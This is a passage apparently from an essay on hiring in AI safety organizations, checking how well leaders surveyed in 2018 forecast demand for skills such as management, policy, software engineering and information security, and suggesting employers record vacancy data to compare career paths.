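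Their forecasts of demand are easier to check. The leaders surveyed in 2018 were asked about the next five years, and they were right that managers and policy experts would remain hard to find. They did worse on software development, which got only six votes across both questions. By late 2021, several safety organizations were short of excellent engineers, though some leaders may have had such engineers in mind when they voted for machine learning expertise. Information security wasn't among the 23 skills in the results, even though Open Philanthropy had been looking for a security expert since February 2018.

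Employers could supply better evidence with little effort. For each vacancy, they could record how they rated the two best candidates, how long the job stayed empty, and what the runner-up did next. After a few years, advisers could compare how much a typical hire on each path had added over the alternative.
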